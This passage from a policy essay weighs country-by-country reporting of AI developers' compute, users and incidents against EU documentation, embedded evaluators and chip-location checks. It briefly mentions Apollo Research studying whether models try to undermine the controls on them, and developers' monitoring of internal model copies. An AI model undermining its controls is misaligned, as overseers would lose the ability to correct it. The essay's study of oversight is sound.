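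Country reports would miss small diversions of chips. If 500 of Cedar's 25,000 chips disappeared, the total would fall by 2%, which ordinary breakage could easily explain. The OECD warns of the same weakness in tax reports, which can hide a subsidiary with huge profits and no staff if another subsidiary in the same country employs thousands. Smugglers presumably prefer to buy through small, obscure companies that would never have to file.

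The training figures could be more revealing when a regulator compares them with what it knows about each model. In the earlier example, Cedar's cluster in the Emirates performed 6.2 × 10^26 operations in six months, of which the new model and its teacher accounted for 1.7 × 10^26. Suppose the next report shows 15 × 10^26 and Cedar has declared models that account for only 2 × 10^26. The remaining 13 × 10^26 may be harmless experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute. But it may also include the training of a powerful model that Cedar is using internally and hasn't declared. The regulator could not tell which from the report, but it would know to ask Cedar how it used the remaining compute.

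### Measuring dependence

Country C's regulator could learn the most from the user column. Suppose three developers report 60, 25 and 15 million accounts there. If the two largest both serve C from data centres in A, an export ban in A or a damaged cable could affect 85% of the accounts. The specimen table would not fully show this dependence, because it lists where inference happens and where users are without linking the two. It would need another column listing the countries whose data centres serve the users in each row.

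The government could then tell hospitals to arrange a backup, or ask the largest developer to give notice before it withdraws a model. It could prepare without any power over the developer, so this use of the reports is the least affected by the gaps between reporting and oversight.

It also fits a well-known argument about what such countries can realistically do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes them as governing models made by companies they can't license or tax. It summarises the view of Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, that they can achieve little by trying to constrain how developers build models and should instead govern how people deploy them. A count of accounts is a start for governing deployment, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a failure, because a million students can manage without a chatbot for a week and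 a single electricity company may not be able to.

### Connecting small incidents

Suppose each country's law treats an incident as serious only if it injures at least five people there. If a fault in Cedar's model injures two people in each of six countries, twelve people are hurt but no government receives a report. The specimen table would also omit these injuries, because it counts only incidents that meet the threshold.

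The law could fix this by applying the threshold to everyone the fault has harmed worldwide. The fault's reference number would then appear in all six rows, and six health ministries would know they had the same problem. Cedar would still have to connect the cases before it could give them a shared number. If it hadn't, an authority would be more likely to notice the pattern if it received short notices of minor incidents from hospitals as well as developers.

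Incident reports have one big advantage over compute reports, because governments often already have the power to act on incidents. Bommasani and colleagues point out that reports of harm can help existing regulators, and that a new AI law may not always be necessary. For example, a medicines regulator that learns that dosing software has given wrong doses in five other countries may be able to take it off the market under medical device rules.

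### Objections and replies

A fair criticism of country reports is that they would not show what a model can do. A model that can help someone design a virus has that ability in every country, so no row in the table would reveal it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold at which the company was supposed to treat their ability to automate AI research as an early warning. METR had access to private company data, and nobody could have reached its judgement by counting chips and users.

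A model can also be dangerous before it has any users. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, which came from an earlier stage of development. Some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model that its staff use. The column for internal models would show that such a model exists, but not how well the company controls it.

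This objection is right about danger, but governments need to know other things too. A detailed report on a model's abilities doesn't show Brazil how many Brazilians use it, or show the Emirates that someone stores its weights near Abu Dhabi. Still, a government that could have only one of the two reports and worried mainly about a catastrophe should choose the one about the model.

#### Thresholds

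A legal compute threshold can go out of date quickly. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would then take 0.5 × 10^26 in two years, and its developer would no longer have to file in a state that uses California's limit. ITIF proposed replacing compute thresholds with performance thresholds, which would change as models improve. But a regulator usually learns what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, as Belfield notes, whereas developers plan their compute in advance.

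Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend having a way to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses. They mention the number of users as one alternative to compute. That metric would suit a country report well, because a developer with 100 million users matters to the countries where those users live, even if it needed little compute. A rule could require a report from any developer above either a compute threshold or a user threshold.

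#### Cost

Frontier developers already send incident reports to several authorities, and some also fill in the G7 questionnaire. Bommasani and colleagues want states to harmonise their rules to reduce this burden. A country-by-country table would add to the burden, but it would cost developers little. Oil and mining companies' payment reports cost about $0.3 million each to prepare, and even ten times that would be small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

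ITIF raises a better point about open-source projects, where many volunteers may contribute and nobody clearly owns the model. The law could solve most of this problem by making the company that trained the model responsible for reporting, since volunteers rarely have enough computing power for 10^26 operations. The cost to governments is probably a more serious problem. If the American tax agency struggled to use foreign data, a small ministry in country C will find it harder, and reports that nobody reads would bring no benefit to justify their cost.

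#### Moving and restructuring

Some multinationals responded to country-by-country tax reporting by moving staff or staying just below the revenue threshold. GAO had expected reporting's economic effect to depend on how many business functions companies moved to low-tax countries. An AI developer can't easily move a data centre, but it can rent chips in another country within months. It could also put its most sensitive work in a separate company.

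If the parent must report on the whole world, moving chips doesn't hide them. Counting companies in a formal partnership as one developer would prevent some avoidance through restructuring. The scheme would still fail if the parent itself moved to a country outside it, but a frontier developer would have to leave behind investors, government contracts and many of its staff, which seems a lot to give up to avoid reporting. A developer is more likely to make cosmetic changes that don't improve safety, such as moving some inference to B so that B's row looks less odd.

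#### Countries that stay out

There is no good answer to the objection that the most important countries may not join. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. If the United States stayed out, other governments could require local subsidiaries to report, but American parent companies can withhold the figures, as they have already done in Romania. Leicht argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that regards control over AI development as a strategic necessity.

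Belfield proposes that governments sell advanced chips only to countries and companies that accept inspections, much as countries get help with nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. This could be a powerful incentive to take part, but it works only if the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, supports the scheme. China has its own reasons to build chips at home and would be harder to persuade.

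A scheme that included the United States but not China would still cover many of the models that people in other countries use, but one that included neither would provide very little information about frontier AI.

### Other ways to see inside a developer

#### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires developers to document each general-purpose model, including its design, its training process and the compute and energy used in training. For the most capable models, they must also describe how they tested for dangerous behaviour. The AI Office can ask for these documents. They are much better evidence of what a model can do than a country table, but they don't list where the chips or users are.

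Governments outside the EU have no right to the documentation that developers must give Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites an argument that developers can easily give Europe full documentation and other countries the minimum, because they can change the paperwork without changing the model. Europe's rules may therefore do little for the countries that most lack information.

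#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety; compute and training information, for example, is commercially sensitive. It prefers to show such information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

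OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations taking part: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrow. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

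NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but is glad it is happening at all.

Others doubt the whole approach. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

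One of the first results of this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a question that no standard form could answer. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose the removal, and Apollo has negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

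A government in country C can read these reports like anyone else, but it can't expect METR to answer questions about the country's citizens. An official form would give the government fewer facts, but it would have a right to receive them.

#### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as part of how it meets its commitments under the accord, and he finds this claim plausible.

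It is too early to know what the auditors will examine or how much they will publish. If they check a company's records of compute and incidents, they could also verify the figures in a country report, much as auditors check banks' public tax reports. The pledge gives foreign governments no right to the results.

#### Checks on chips

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip an identity number, recording who owns it and inspecting chips at random, with location checks built into the chips later. A government could then find out where a particular chip is, which a country total can't show. This system is the best tool for catching smugglers, but it would reveal nothing about users or incidents.

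| Tool | What a model can do | Where compute is | Use in each country | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI country report (proposed) | Almost nothing | Totals for each country | Yes | Home regulator and partner governments |
| EU model documentation | Design, training and test results | Amount used for training, not its location | No | EU authorities, on request |
| Embedded evaluators | Most detailed, including unreleased models | Perhaps, but the company may redact it | Not a focus so far | Evaluators; the public sees an edited report |
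| Auditors under the accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| Chip-location checks | Nothing | Individual chips | No | Whoever runs the checks |

Supporters of the different tools mostly want to solve different problems. Anthropic and Apollo Research favour embedded evaluators because they worry about what models do inside a company before release. Belfield favours usage reports, inspections and chip checks because he wants to rule out secret training. Bommasani and colleagues prefer combining outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of harm. Only the country report is designed to show a government how much its people use a foreign developer's models, and so far no government has asked for one.
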